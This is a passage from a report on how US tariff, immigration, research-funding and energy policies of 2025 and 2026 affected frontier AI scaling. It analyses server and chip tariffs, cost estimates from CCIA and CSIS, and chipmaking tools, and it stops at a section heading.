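# US policies of 2025 that worked against faster frontier AI scaling

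## What frontier AI scaling needs and what changed in 2025

In 2025 the United States government made faster development of artificial intelligence (AI) a national goal. That year it also taxed a wide range of imports, raised the cost of hiring skilled foreigners, cancelled university research grants and delayed some new power supply. American AI companies run on imported hardware, recruit researchers worldwide, build on university science and use a lot of electricity. These policies therefore worked against the goal, at least in the short run.

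The Trump White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, alongside three executive orders. In the plan, three senior officials wrote that the country needs to "innovate faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 near-term actions in the document. Many of them address domestic obstacles, such as slow environmental permits, burdensome state AI laws and an energy supply that the officials say has stagnated since the 1970s. The officials also recommended that the government prioritize investment in AI research. The plan's table of contents has headings for biosecurity and for deepfakes in court, but none for immigration or tariffs.

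Trump justified the restrictive measures as serving American leadership and national security. In *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), the proclamation that put a $100,000 price on new H-1B visas (the main US temporary work visa for jobs that need a degree), he argued that abuse of the program discourages Americans from careers in science and technology and so puts American leadership at risk. A later tariff on advanced chips rested on a finding that the current level of imports threatens national security, according to *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Both arguments are about the long run, when the country would have more engineers and factories of its own. Until then, a company that pays more for a server in 2025, or loses a hire, gets nothing back. Much of the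 conflict between these measures and faster AI scaling is therefore about timing, which depends on what AI developers need and how long each thing takes to supply.

### The five inputs and their lead times

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, identifies the five developers that probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and research effort. Compute is the computing work that trains and runs a model, or the chips that supply it. Models trained with more compute, power and data have consistently performed better, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*,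 so anything that changes the price or delivery date of hardware can affect how good the models are.

Scaling needs chips and servers, buildings and power, skilled people, research ideas, and capital. A chip shortage slows it soonest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates that a company waits about half a year for an order of tens of thousands of chips, so delivery problems show within months. Chip factories (fabs) take much longer, about two years for a major upgrade and four to five for a new cutting-edge plant, so money spent on American fabs in 2025 could do little for the chip supply of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the tightest bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the memory itself. Most of that work takes place in East Asia.

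A data center for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, though some of those dates are projections. Faster construction is possible, as xAI showed by building its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Still, a transformer or power plant that fell behind schedule in 2025 would mostly affect capacity due in 2026 to 2028. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of average US generation.

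When an experienced researcher cannot get a visa, the laboratory loses that person's work immediately, but when a student gives up on an American doctorate in the autumn of 2025, the loss comes around 2030 or 2031, because the degree takes five or six years. Both losses could be large, since foreign workers held 26.1 percent of American computer and mathematical jobs in 2019, according to the H-1B proclamation. Research ideas have no standard lead time. A university result may enter a commercial model within a year, after a decade, or never, and the companies also do much research of their own.

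Capital has been the easiest input to find. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, far more than a young company can pay out of profits. Yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Google and Broadcom, which both gain from selling the hardware, promised to absorb part of the lenders' losses if payments stop. The analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. If so, a policy that only makes hardware more expensive may do less harm than one that delays it. But in June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five big technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months, which leaves them more vulnerable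 if lenders become less willing to lend.

By December 2026, enough time had passed for a lost shipment or a lost hire to affect a company's work, but it was too early to see the effects of a fab that tariffs had delayed or a student who had chosen another country.

### How fast the frontier is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with figures as of November 5, 2026. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Frontier developers have increased their training compute faster than chip sales have grown, partly by training for longer and partly by taking a larger share of the chips.

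The fivefold figure is of little use for judging the policies of 2025, because Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Epoch AI has more recent data on spending, and reported on November 18, 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue has kept pace. The two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

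### The main measures

The table lists the main federal measures of 2025 and a January 2026 chip tariff that grew out of a 2025 investigation. "IEEPA tariffs" are the broad import taxes that Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. The last column shows the direction each measure would push American frontier AI if nothing offset it.

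| Date | Measure | Input | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Declaration of a national energy emergency, to speed up energy projects | Buildings and power | Faster |
| January 20, 2025 | Pause on new federal approvals for wind farms | Buildings and power | Slower |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan | None directly | Faster |
| February 1, 2025 | First IEEPA tariffs, on Canada, Mexico and China | Chips and servers; buildings and power | Slower |
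| March 12, 2025 | 25% tariffs on steel and aluminum from all countries, doubled for most on June 4 | Buildings and power | Slower |
| April 2, 2025 | IEEPA tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all imports | Chips and servers; buildings and power | Slower |
| April 11, 2025 | Exemption for computers, chips and chipmaking machines, backdated to April 5 | Chips and servers | Faster than under the April 2 order |
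| April 18, 2025 | Grant cancellations at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university computer science | People; ideas | Slower |
| May 27, 2025 | Pause on new student visa interviews, until June 18 | People | Slower |
| June 4, 2025 | Full or partial entry ban for citizens of 19 countries | People | Slower |
| July 4, 2025 | Return of full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole price of equipment in the year of purchase | Capital | Faster |
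| July 4, 2025 | Early end to tax credits for wind and solar power, in the same law | Buildings and power | Slower |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan and three executive orders, one of them on data center permits | Buildings and power | Faster |
| August 1, 2025 | 50% tariff on many copper products | Buildings and power | Slower |
| September 4, 2025 | Immigration raid on a battery plant construction site in Georgia | People; buildings and power | Slower |
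| September 19, 2025 | $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers from abroad, for 12 months from September 21 unless extended | People | Slower |
| November 24, 2025 | Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science | Ideas | Faster |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | None directly | Faster |
| January 14, 2026 | 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, with an exemption for US data centers | Chips and servers | Slower |

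### What counts as slower

A policy slows frontier AI if a given level of capability arrives later than it would have without the policy. Measuring the effect therefore requires a comparison with this counterfactual rather than with the previous year's growth. If a company triples its compute in a year but would have quadrupled it without the policy, it ends the year with a quarter less compute than it would have had. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses delay in the same sense. It links growth in compute to growth in the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, then estimates how much later a given level arrives when compute grows more slowly.

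The policies may have done harm despite the boom of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put that year's AI capital spending by the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centers, at nearly $700 billion, but reported that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

A slowdown would not prove that the policies did harm either. Growth in new chip capacity dropped from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and that drop began before any measure in the table. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. The September 2025 article on lead times predicted a slowdown for reasons unrelated to tariffs or visas: each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of construction and waiting, and investors want to see results before they commit to the next step. On that reasoning,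 a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, and by November 2026 the company's compute spending was growing threefold. Because so many other factors affect the totals, evidence about policy has to come from its direct effects, namely the duties that companies paid and the researchers who did not come.

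The verdict also depends on which policy is the baseline, as the treatment of servers in April 2025 shows. Taft's *Executive Order 14257* explains that Trump's order of April 2 set a 10 percent tariff on virtually all imports, with higher rates for some countries that he soon suspended. The order exempted semiconductors but not finished computers. On April 11, in the White House's *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (2025), Trump defined semiconductors to include computers, their parts and chipmaking machines, and ordered refunds of duties collected since April 5. This was a large relief for AI companies compared with the original order, but it mostly restored the policy of January 2025. The best available policy might have exempted the steel and electrical equipment in a data center as well as the computers.

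January 2025 is the natural baseline for judging whether the government sped AI up or slowed it down. That baseline has to include changes already scheduled in law, such as the yearly reduction in the tax write-off for equipment. Measuring against policies as first announced favors the administration, because every threat it withdraws counts as help. A comparison with the best available policy is biased against the administration, because a critic can always imagine something better. It is worth little unless the critic names the alternative, but it does fit one common complaint, that a government seeking AI dominance passed up easy ways to achieve it, such as more visas for AI researchers.

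A smaller US supply of compute would not necessarily leave frontier developers with less. Epoch AI estimates that the five richest developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could make up a shortfall by outbidding other buyers. They were doing so in 2026, when the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent. This works only until they hold most of the compute. If the two largest buyers start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. A chip shortage would then fall mainly on them.

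A policy can also slow American laboratories more than it slows AI progress worldwide. A researcher whom the United States turns away may do the same work in London or Toronto, and a chip that never reaches Texas may run in another country. But few other countries could host the biggest projects. Thirty gigawatts would take about a quarter of Japan's power generation capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, by Epoch AI's figures. It would take only 2.5 percent of China's, but China is short of computing hardware. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. As long as that gap lasts, a compute shortage that slows American laboratories probably slows the world's frontier by nearly as much, while a loss of researchers may set the United States back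 far more than the world.

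## Tariffs on imported chips and servers

A tariff on servers would be the most direct way for US trade policy to cause a compute shortage at home. The country imports more than 95 percent of its servers, according to Census Bureau figures in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Trump taxed servers for a few days in April 2025, threatened a far higher chip tariff that August, and had officials working on another in late 2026. But servers bound for large American data centers have mostly entered free of these tariffs, unless they came from China. AI companies did pay more for some of the equipment around the servers, and in December 2026 they still did not know how long the exemption would last.

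### How servers escaped the tariffs

Importers pay US customs a percentage of their goods' value as a tariff, at a rate that depends on the goods' code in the national tariff schedule. The White House memorandum on Trump's exemption of April 11, 2025 therefore lists the exempt goods by code. It includes 8471, for computers and servers; 8473.30, for their parts, such as graphics cards; 8517.62, for network switches and routers; and 8542, for processors and memory chips. Because Trump backdated the exemption and ordered refunds, the 10 percent tariff of April 2 cost server importers almost nothing.

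The exemption covered only that tariff. A separate IEEPA tariff of 20 percent on all Chinese goods had no exemption for electronics, according to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an economics newsletter article from autumn 2025. China was the only supplier whose computer sales to the United States had fallen that year.

Officials called the exemption temporary from the start. In April 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into chips, chipmaking tools and products that contain chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that electronics tariffs would come "in a month or two". In August Trump threatened a 100 percent rate and said he would sign the tariffs within two weeks, but both his deadline and Lutnick's passed without a tariff.

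On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a much smaller tariff. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and goods that contain them, starting the next day. According to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026), the tariff applies to three product codes, and within them only to goods with a logic chip in one of two narrow performance bands. The bands run from 14,000 to 17,500 and from 20,800 to 21,100 in total processing performance, a score that US export rules use to rank chips by speed. Each band also has limits on memory bandwidth. Supply Chain Dive names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main chips covered. Both went on sale in 2024. This tariff does not apply to newer chips that score above 21,100,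 whatever their use.

Trump exempted chips, including the H200, if they are imported for US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. The data center exemption applies only to sites above 100 megawatts, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (June 2026, updated in October). That limit hardly affects the frontier developers, whose new sites are often several times as large. The tariff's remaining target is chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the covered goods as those "not intended for use in the United States". Importers usually get a tariff refunded when they re-export the goods, but Trump ruled out refunds for this one.

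The Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs in February 2026. That removed the 20 percent tariff on Chinese computers but made little difference to servers from Taiwan or Mexico, because importers had not been paying the tariffs on those. Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary one of 10 percent under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which ran until July 24 (TechNews, *美公布 301 調查結果，台灣適用稅率 10%*, 2026). New Section 301 tariffs took effect that day on 60 economies that the government says fail to keep out goods made with forced labor. The rates for Asian manufacturers are 10 to 12.5 percent (Hsiao, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, 2026).

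The forced-labor tariffs probably had little effect on the supply of AI hardware. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reported that they apply only to certain Taiwanese goods. TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) reported that the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected little effect on the chip industry. In October, CCIA asked the government to keep the data center exemption, widen it, and extend it to the next round of Section 301 tariffs. It did not name the July tariffs among its main requests, although its members would have had reason to object to a 10 percent tariff on servers.

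### Whether the next tariffs would spare servers

Two more tariffs were pending on December 5, 2026. The first would spare servers from Taiwan as drafted. The second might not.

On November 25, 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies have too much manufacturing capacity and that this burdens American commerce, and it proposed new Section 301 tariffs on imports from them. The proposed ceilings are 15 percent for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union, 18 percent for Malaysia and Thailand, 20 percent for China and 35 percent for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Written comments are due by January 5, 2027, and hearings open on January 25. The tariffs will not be collected before USTR makes a final decision.

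The notice for Taiwan lists goods that would stay exempt. *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, goes through the list by product code. Servers, processing units, storage, circuit boards, network switches, processors and memory chips would be exempt for any use. Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers would be exempt only if they go into civil aircraft. A complete AI server rack would therefore enter free, while a company that imported the power supplies and fans separately and assembled the rack in Texas would pay 15 percent on those parts, or up to 25 percent under an alternative proposal. This conflicts with the measure's aim of bringing manufacturing home. Companies have until January to ask for changes.

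Each country's notice has its own list, so the Taiwan list does not settle how servers from other countries will be treated. USTR had made no finding on Mexico by early December, leaving the treatment of Mexican servers undecided. Mexico exported $80 billion of servers in 2025, almost as much as Taiwan's $86 billion, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

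The other pending measure is a wider chip tariff. In the January proclamation, Trump said that he might impose "significant tariffs" on chips and products that contain them after trade negotiations ended, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In late August 2026, news outlets reported that officials were preparing the tariff. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* said that it could cover data center servers, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* said that the January exemptions might end. Officials had not decided the rate or the rules for exemptions, according to 정 (2026), in *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토*, a Korean report that drew on CNBC. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that Lutnick said in September that a broad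 tariff was coming but that companies that commit to US manufacturing would be exempt.

USTR's exemptions from its draft Section 301 tariffs could not offset a harsh Section 232 tariff on chips, because they apply only to the Section 301 tariffs. USTR left out goods already under Section 232 tariffs so that importers would not pay twice. If Trump ends the data center exemption in the chip tariff, importers could owe that tariff in full on a Taiwanese server that is still exempt from the Section 301 tariffs.

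### What importers paid

Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, has the best measurement of what the tariffs of 2025 cost AI companies. Customs codes don't identify which goods are for AI data centers. A count of chips and servers alone misses transformers, cooling machines and copper, while a broad count of electronics includes laptops and phones. Waugh gave a language model all 18,364 ten-digit product codes in US trade data, with descriptions of the industries they belong to, and asked it to rate each code's relevance to building and running AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. It rated 645 codes high. The model also wrote a reason for each rating, which readers can check. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), the bank's summary of the work, reports that other prompts and a simpler matching method without a language model gave similar results.

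AI-related goods faced an effective tariff rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for goods unrelated to AI. The effective rate is the tariffs due on a group of imports divided by their value. Exemptions, mainly the one for computers and electronics, covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports, and that share changed little after the Supreme Court ruling. Imports of AI-related goods reached $379 billion in 2025, 73 percent more than in 2023. According to Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), they made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, and other imports grew by only 3 percent from 2023 to 2025.

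Tariffs averaging 4.5 percent on $379 billion of AI-related imports came to about $17 billion. At the 12.1 percent average for other goods, importers would have paid about $46 billion, so the lighter treatment saved them around $29 billion in a year. If importers paid nothing on the exempt 69 percent, they paid an average of about 14.5 percent on the other 31 percent, more than the average for goods unrelated to AI. That 31 percent includes much of the electrical and cooling equipment, whose tariffs are discussed later with the metal tariffs.

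Waugh's total probably overstates what AI developers paid, because the 645 codes include refined copper, a lot of which goes into houses and cars. But tariffs also let domestic producers raise their prices, which customs data do not show. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) puts expected US data center spending in 2025 at more than half a trillion dollars. Even if data centers had paid the whole $17 billion, their costs would have risen only about 3 percent, a small increase for companies that have trouble getting enough chips at any price.

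According to the newsletter Apricitas, the tariff exemption for computers covered $34 billion of imports a month by early autumn 2025. Without it, Apricitas estimates, importers would have paid about $8.9 billion more by then at the 10 percent base rate, or $19.2 billion more at the country rates in force at the time. A $19 billion bill would have hurt and might have bankrupted some heavily indebted data center builders, but Amazon and Microsoft could have paid it. The estimates therefore don't support the newsletter's conclusion that the AI boom "would simply be impossible" if technology companies paid the same tariffs as carmakers and homebuilders.

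A more convincing argument in the same article is that the tariffs made AI a cheaper investment relative to almost everything else. In 2025 a company that built an aircraft factory paid tariffs on its machines, while a company that built a data center paid none on its computers. Some of the capital, electricians and building sites that factories would have used may have gone to data centers. Nobody has measured this benefit to AI, but it slightly offsets the $17 billion.

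The January 2026 tariff added little to costs. *A Semi-semiconductor Tariff*, from the center-right American Action Forum, estimates that the United States imported about $241 billion of chips and related parts in 2025 and charged an average tariff of about 0.7 percent on them. A 25 percent tariff on those imports without exceptions would raise costs by nearly $31 billion a year. Trade deals that cap the rate for Europe, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, duty-free entry for most Mexican and Canadian goods, and an assumed low rate for Taiwan would reduce that to about $10 billion. If nearly 60 percent of the remainder is exempt because of how it is used, the cost would fall to about $4 billion.

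Even the $4 billion estimate is probably too high, because it starts from all chip imports, while the proclamation covers only chips in the two performance bands. Customs data also suggest a lower figure. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying" the tariff.

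### Estimates for tariffs that never took effect

The large figures in the debate, from $90 billion a year to $1.4 trillion, are projections for tariffs that no importer has paid. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, wrote one of the two best-known analyses and paid for the other, which CSIS published. Its members would pay the tariff, so the assumptions in both analyses deserve a close look.

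CCIA asked in June 2026 what would happen if the 25 percent tariff applied to data centers and covered servers as well as chips. Trevor Wagener, its chief economist, multiplied three numbers. Computing equipment makes up 78 percent of data center spending, the United States imports about 80 percent of that equipment, and the tariff is 25 percent:

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

Building a data center would therefore cost 15.6 percent more if buyers pay the whole tariff. The 78 percent is a market research firm's figure for 2024. CSIS uses McKinsey's lower shares, which add up to about 66 percent and would give an increase of 13 percent. The 80 percent is the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70 to 90 percent. Using the low or high end of that range would only change the result to 13.7 or 17.6 percent, although The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently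 touch* describes this assumption as the one that affects the result most.

The assumptions about how builders would respond matter more. Wagener took McKinsey's projection of $2.7 trillion in US data center spending for 2025 to 2030 and removed one year, leaving $2.25 trillion. He then divided the spending among three types of builder and assumed a share of each type's spending that companies would cancel, move abroad or delay past 2030.

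| Type of builder | Share of spending | Assumed share lost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers that build with their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers that borrow, such as CoreWeave | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| All | 100% | | 20% |

A fifth of $2.25 trillion is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year for five years. Wagener chose the 10, 40 and 20 percent as plausible values rather than estimating them from past behavior. The 40 percent accounts for more than half of the total loss, and replacing it with 20 percent lowers the total from $450 billion to $315 billion.

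Wagener's reason for the 40 percent is weak because it treats a one-time cost increase as if it cancelled a yearly return. Wagener argues that developers that borrow expect to earn 11 to 19 percent on their own money, so a 15.6 percent cost increase would use up "roughly the entire" margin. How far the return falls depends on how much the developer has borrowed and whether it can charge its customers more. Developers probably could have charged more in 2026, since the hourly price of AI chips was rising, but one with a fixed-price contract would be hurt more.

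In October CCIA doubled its estimate of investment at risk to $180 billion a year, or $900 billion from 2027 to 2031. The added cost per data center was still 15.6 percent, but the total rose because companies were planning to build far more. If Wagener still assumed that a fifth of planned investment would be lost, the plans had grown to about $4.5 trillion.

The update also responds to the complaint that servers from Mexico are widening the trade deficit. Mexico shipped 9 percent fewer processing units to the United States in 2025 than in 2019, while the average value of a unit rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that servers are getting more expensive and that a tariff would make this worse. But some of the increase surely reflects quality, since a 2025 AI server does far more work than a typical 2019 machine, so a higher price per unit does not mean that compute has become more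 expensive. CCIA argues more convincingly that a tariff against excess capacity makes no sense for a product in short supply.

CSIS modeled a harsher case, with a main scenario of a 100 percent tariff on all chips and everything that contains them. It estimates that chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar spent on a data center, or about $1.44 trillion of $2.7 trillion in data center spending. In this scenario, the tariff adds the entire $1.44 trillion to the cost, raising the total to $4.14 trillion.

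CSIS applies the tariff to the full $1.44 trillion chip bill, but a tariff falls only on imports, and CSIS says in the same paragraph that 60 percent of the chips used in the United States are imported. Sixty percent of the bill is about $0.86 trillion. CSIS does not explain the difference. American chipmakers might raise their prices to match taxed imports, or data centers might import nearly all their chips even though the country as a whole does not. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. If it is right, $1.44 trillion is closer to the taxable amount, and the 60 percent figure does not belong in the calculation.

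The scenario that exempts Taiwan has a similar problem. CSIS subtracts Taiwan's 44.2 percent from the 60 percent and finds that a tariff would apply to 15.8 percent of data center chips. It then raises the chip bill by 31.6 percent, exactly twice as much, and starts from a bill of $1.2 trillion instead of $1.44 trillion, again without giving a reason. The resulting increase is $379 billion, while a 15.8 percent increase on the original bill would have been about $228 billion.

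CSIS says that the 100 percent case is "not the expected path". Two of its other findings are more relevant to the tariff that officials were preparing. About 80 percent of the chips that the United States imports arrive inside other products, so exempting bare chips but not servers would reduce the burden by only about a fifth. Exempting every company with factories or pledged investments in the United States would leave a tariff that adds very little cost, because Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips) and the hyperscalers have all made such pledges. Lutnick described a similar exemption in September. If he meant it literally, the $90 billion and $180 billion estimates are for a tariff that the administration does not intend to impose.

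### Who pays when chips are scarce

CCIA assumes that buyers would pay close to 100 percent of the tariff, because a few companies control the supply chain and no American factory could replace them. Buyers therefore could not avoid the tariff by buying American, but their share would also depend on how much sellers had to lower their prices, which depends on what else the sellers could do with the chips.

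The output of AI chips is nearly fixed for a year or two, because new production lines take that long to build. Suppose American buyers will pay up to $5 million for a server rack, foreign buyers will pay up to $3.5 million, and there are too few racks to meet American demand. Without a tariff, a rack sells for $5 million. With a 25 percent tariff, an American buyer who still spends $5 million in total pays the seller $4 million and customs $1 million. The $4 million is still more than foreign buyers will pay, so every rack goes to the United States and the seller bears the whole tariff. If foreign buyers would pay $4.5 million, the seller would earn more abroad, and American data centers would lose racks.

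The real market falls somewhere between those cases. Nvidia has room to absorb a tariff, since it kept about 75 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue after production costs. American companies also buy so many of its chips that the rest of the world could not easily take them all at current prices. But Nvidia may already charge less than buyers would be willing to pay, which would help explain why customers wait in line. In that case, it could pass the tariff on and still sell every chip. AI developers would then pay more for the same amount of compute, and the extra money would go to the Treasury.

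American companies could also put the chips in another country. The hyperscalers already have campuses in Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. CCIA counts a data center that moves to Norway as a loss. The United States does lose the construction jobs, but the move does little to slow frontier AI, because the same company can train the same model in Norway. Even a cancelled data center may not reduce the world's compute. If a developer in Ohio gives up, its chips go to the next customer, who may well be a frontier laboratory with more cash.

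Trade data offer some evidence that suppliers shift hardware from one country to another. In the second quarter of 2025, Taiwan's exports of servers and related parts to the United States kept rising while those to the rest of the world fell. De Soyres and colleagues suggest that suppliers may have redirected some shipments to American buyers. The United States exempted servers from tariffs at the time, and a tariff could lead suppliers to redirect shipments to other countries instead.

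A sudden tariff could still cause delays, because a company with a finished building in Texas and no spare power in Norway cannot move its racks within a month. The harm would also grow over time. If a tariff cut Nvidia's margins or its customers' orders, TSMC and the memory makers would have less reason to expand, and fewer chips would be available worldwide two or three years later. CCIA and CSIS did not estimate that effect, although it is probably the main way a server tariff could permanently slow frontier AI.

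### Uncertainty and early buying

Companies that expect a tariff try to import before it starts. According to de Soyres and colleagues, world imports of servers, graphics cards and their parts jumped in the first quarter of 2025, partly for this reason, and then stayed at about the new level through July. Early buying can get a developer its chips sooner, but it does not create more chips. It also makes the trade data harder to interpret, because a fall in imports the following quarter may only mean that companies had already stocked up. The Section 301 proposals could prompt another round of early buying in early 2027, according to Newsroom America.

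Uncertainty about the exemption is harder to deal with, because a data center takes longer to build than any tariff rule has lasted. In the January proclamation, Trump told the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had not published the report by August 27, according to The Next Web, and companies were planning as if the exemption would last. A company that orders chips for delivery in 2027 does not know whether it will owe a 25 percent tariff or none.

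Companies show little sign of delaying AI investment because of possible tariffs, although standard investment theory predicts that they wait when they face a large cost that may or may not come. AI-related imports in January 2026 were 111 percent above the monthly average for 2023, and the amount of investment that CCIA considers at risk doubled between June and October. Demand for compute is so high that a developer may lose more by waiting than by paying the tariff. Small builders are more exposed, because sites under 100 megawatts fall outside the data center exemption and lenders may ask for a larger margin of safety. The trade deficit adds to the risk. Waugh estimates that the goods deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom, so servers stand out as a target for an administration that wants to reduce it.

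### The case for chip tariffs

The administration justifies the tariffs by the risk that imports could stop. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, said in August that bringing chipmaking back was a top priority for Trump. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs, according to the proclamation in the Federal Register. Radar, missiles, power grids and phone networks depend on chips. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, and a tariff exemption for data centers would not restore it. An AI developer has reason to share that concern, because it would lose far more from a blockade than from a 25 percent tariff.

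A tariff could plausibly make American-made chips cheaper than imported ones. Chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona cost about 50 percent more to produce than those from Taiwan. Nvidia's margins suggest that production is about a quarter of the price of its chips. If so, the extra cost of producing in Arizona is roughly 12 percent of the price, less than a 25 percent tariff on the full value.

Until new American chip plants open, a tariff makes data centers more expensive without giving their builders a domestic alternative. American chipmaking capacity should triple between 2024 and 2032, according to an industry projection that CSIS cites, but CCIA expects the country to depend on Taiwan and South Korea through at least 2030. Exempting hyperscalers avoids the added expense but removes much of the incentive the tariff gives them to buy American chips. Exempting only companies that invest in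 the United States is a compromise, but Apricitas points out that most large electronics makers already have such investments. For that to work, the government would have to require plants beyond those already promised and check that companies build them.

CSIS recommends that the government exempt chips for American data centers from tariffs for five years, then phase the tariffs in as domestic output reaches set milestones, measured in silicon wafers per month. Companies would have to report each year where they buy their chips and what they are building in the United States.

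## Tariffs on chipmaking tools and the cost of US chip factories

A tariff on chipmaking tools would work against the chip tariffs by raising the cost of the American fabs they are meant to encourage. Trump threatened such a tariff but had not imposed one by December 5, 2026. Meanwhile, Congress enlarged the tax credit for building fabs. As a result, building an American fab in 2026 probably cost less after tax than it would have under the policies of January 2025.

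### What a fab buys

A fab puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps, using more than 50 types of specialized equipment, according to comments to the Commerce Department from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group for American chipmakers. Deposition machines add thin films to the wafer, lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light, and etching machines remove material. Companies based in the United States, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, have almost half of the world market for these tools, and companies in allied countries, mainly Japan and the Netherlands, have nearly all of the rest.

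Lithography is the exception to American strength in chipmaking tools. The association says that American companies rely entirely on the European Union for critical lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of advanced chips, and each costs more than $200 million. No American version exists, so a fab's owner can only pay the tariff or build in another country.

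American companies also build many of their chipmaking tools abroad, Lam in Malaysia and Applied Materials in Singapore. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), a business lobby, told the department that tools contain thousands of components and that some critical inputs have only one source in the world, which is outside the United States.

### What importers of tools have paid

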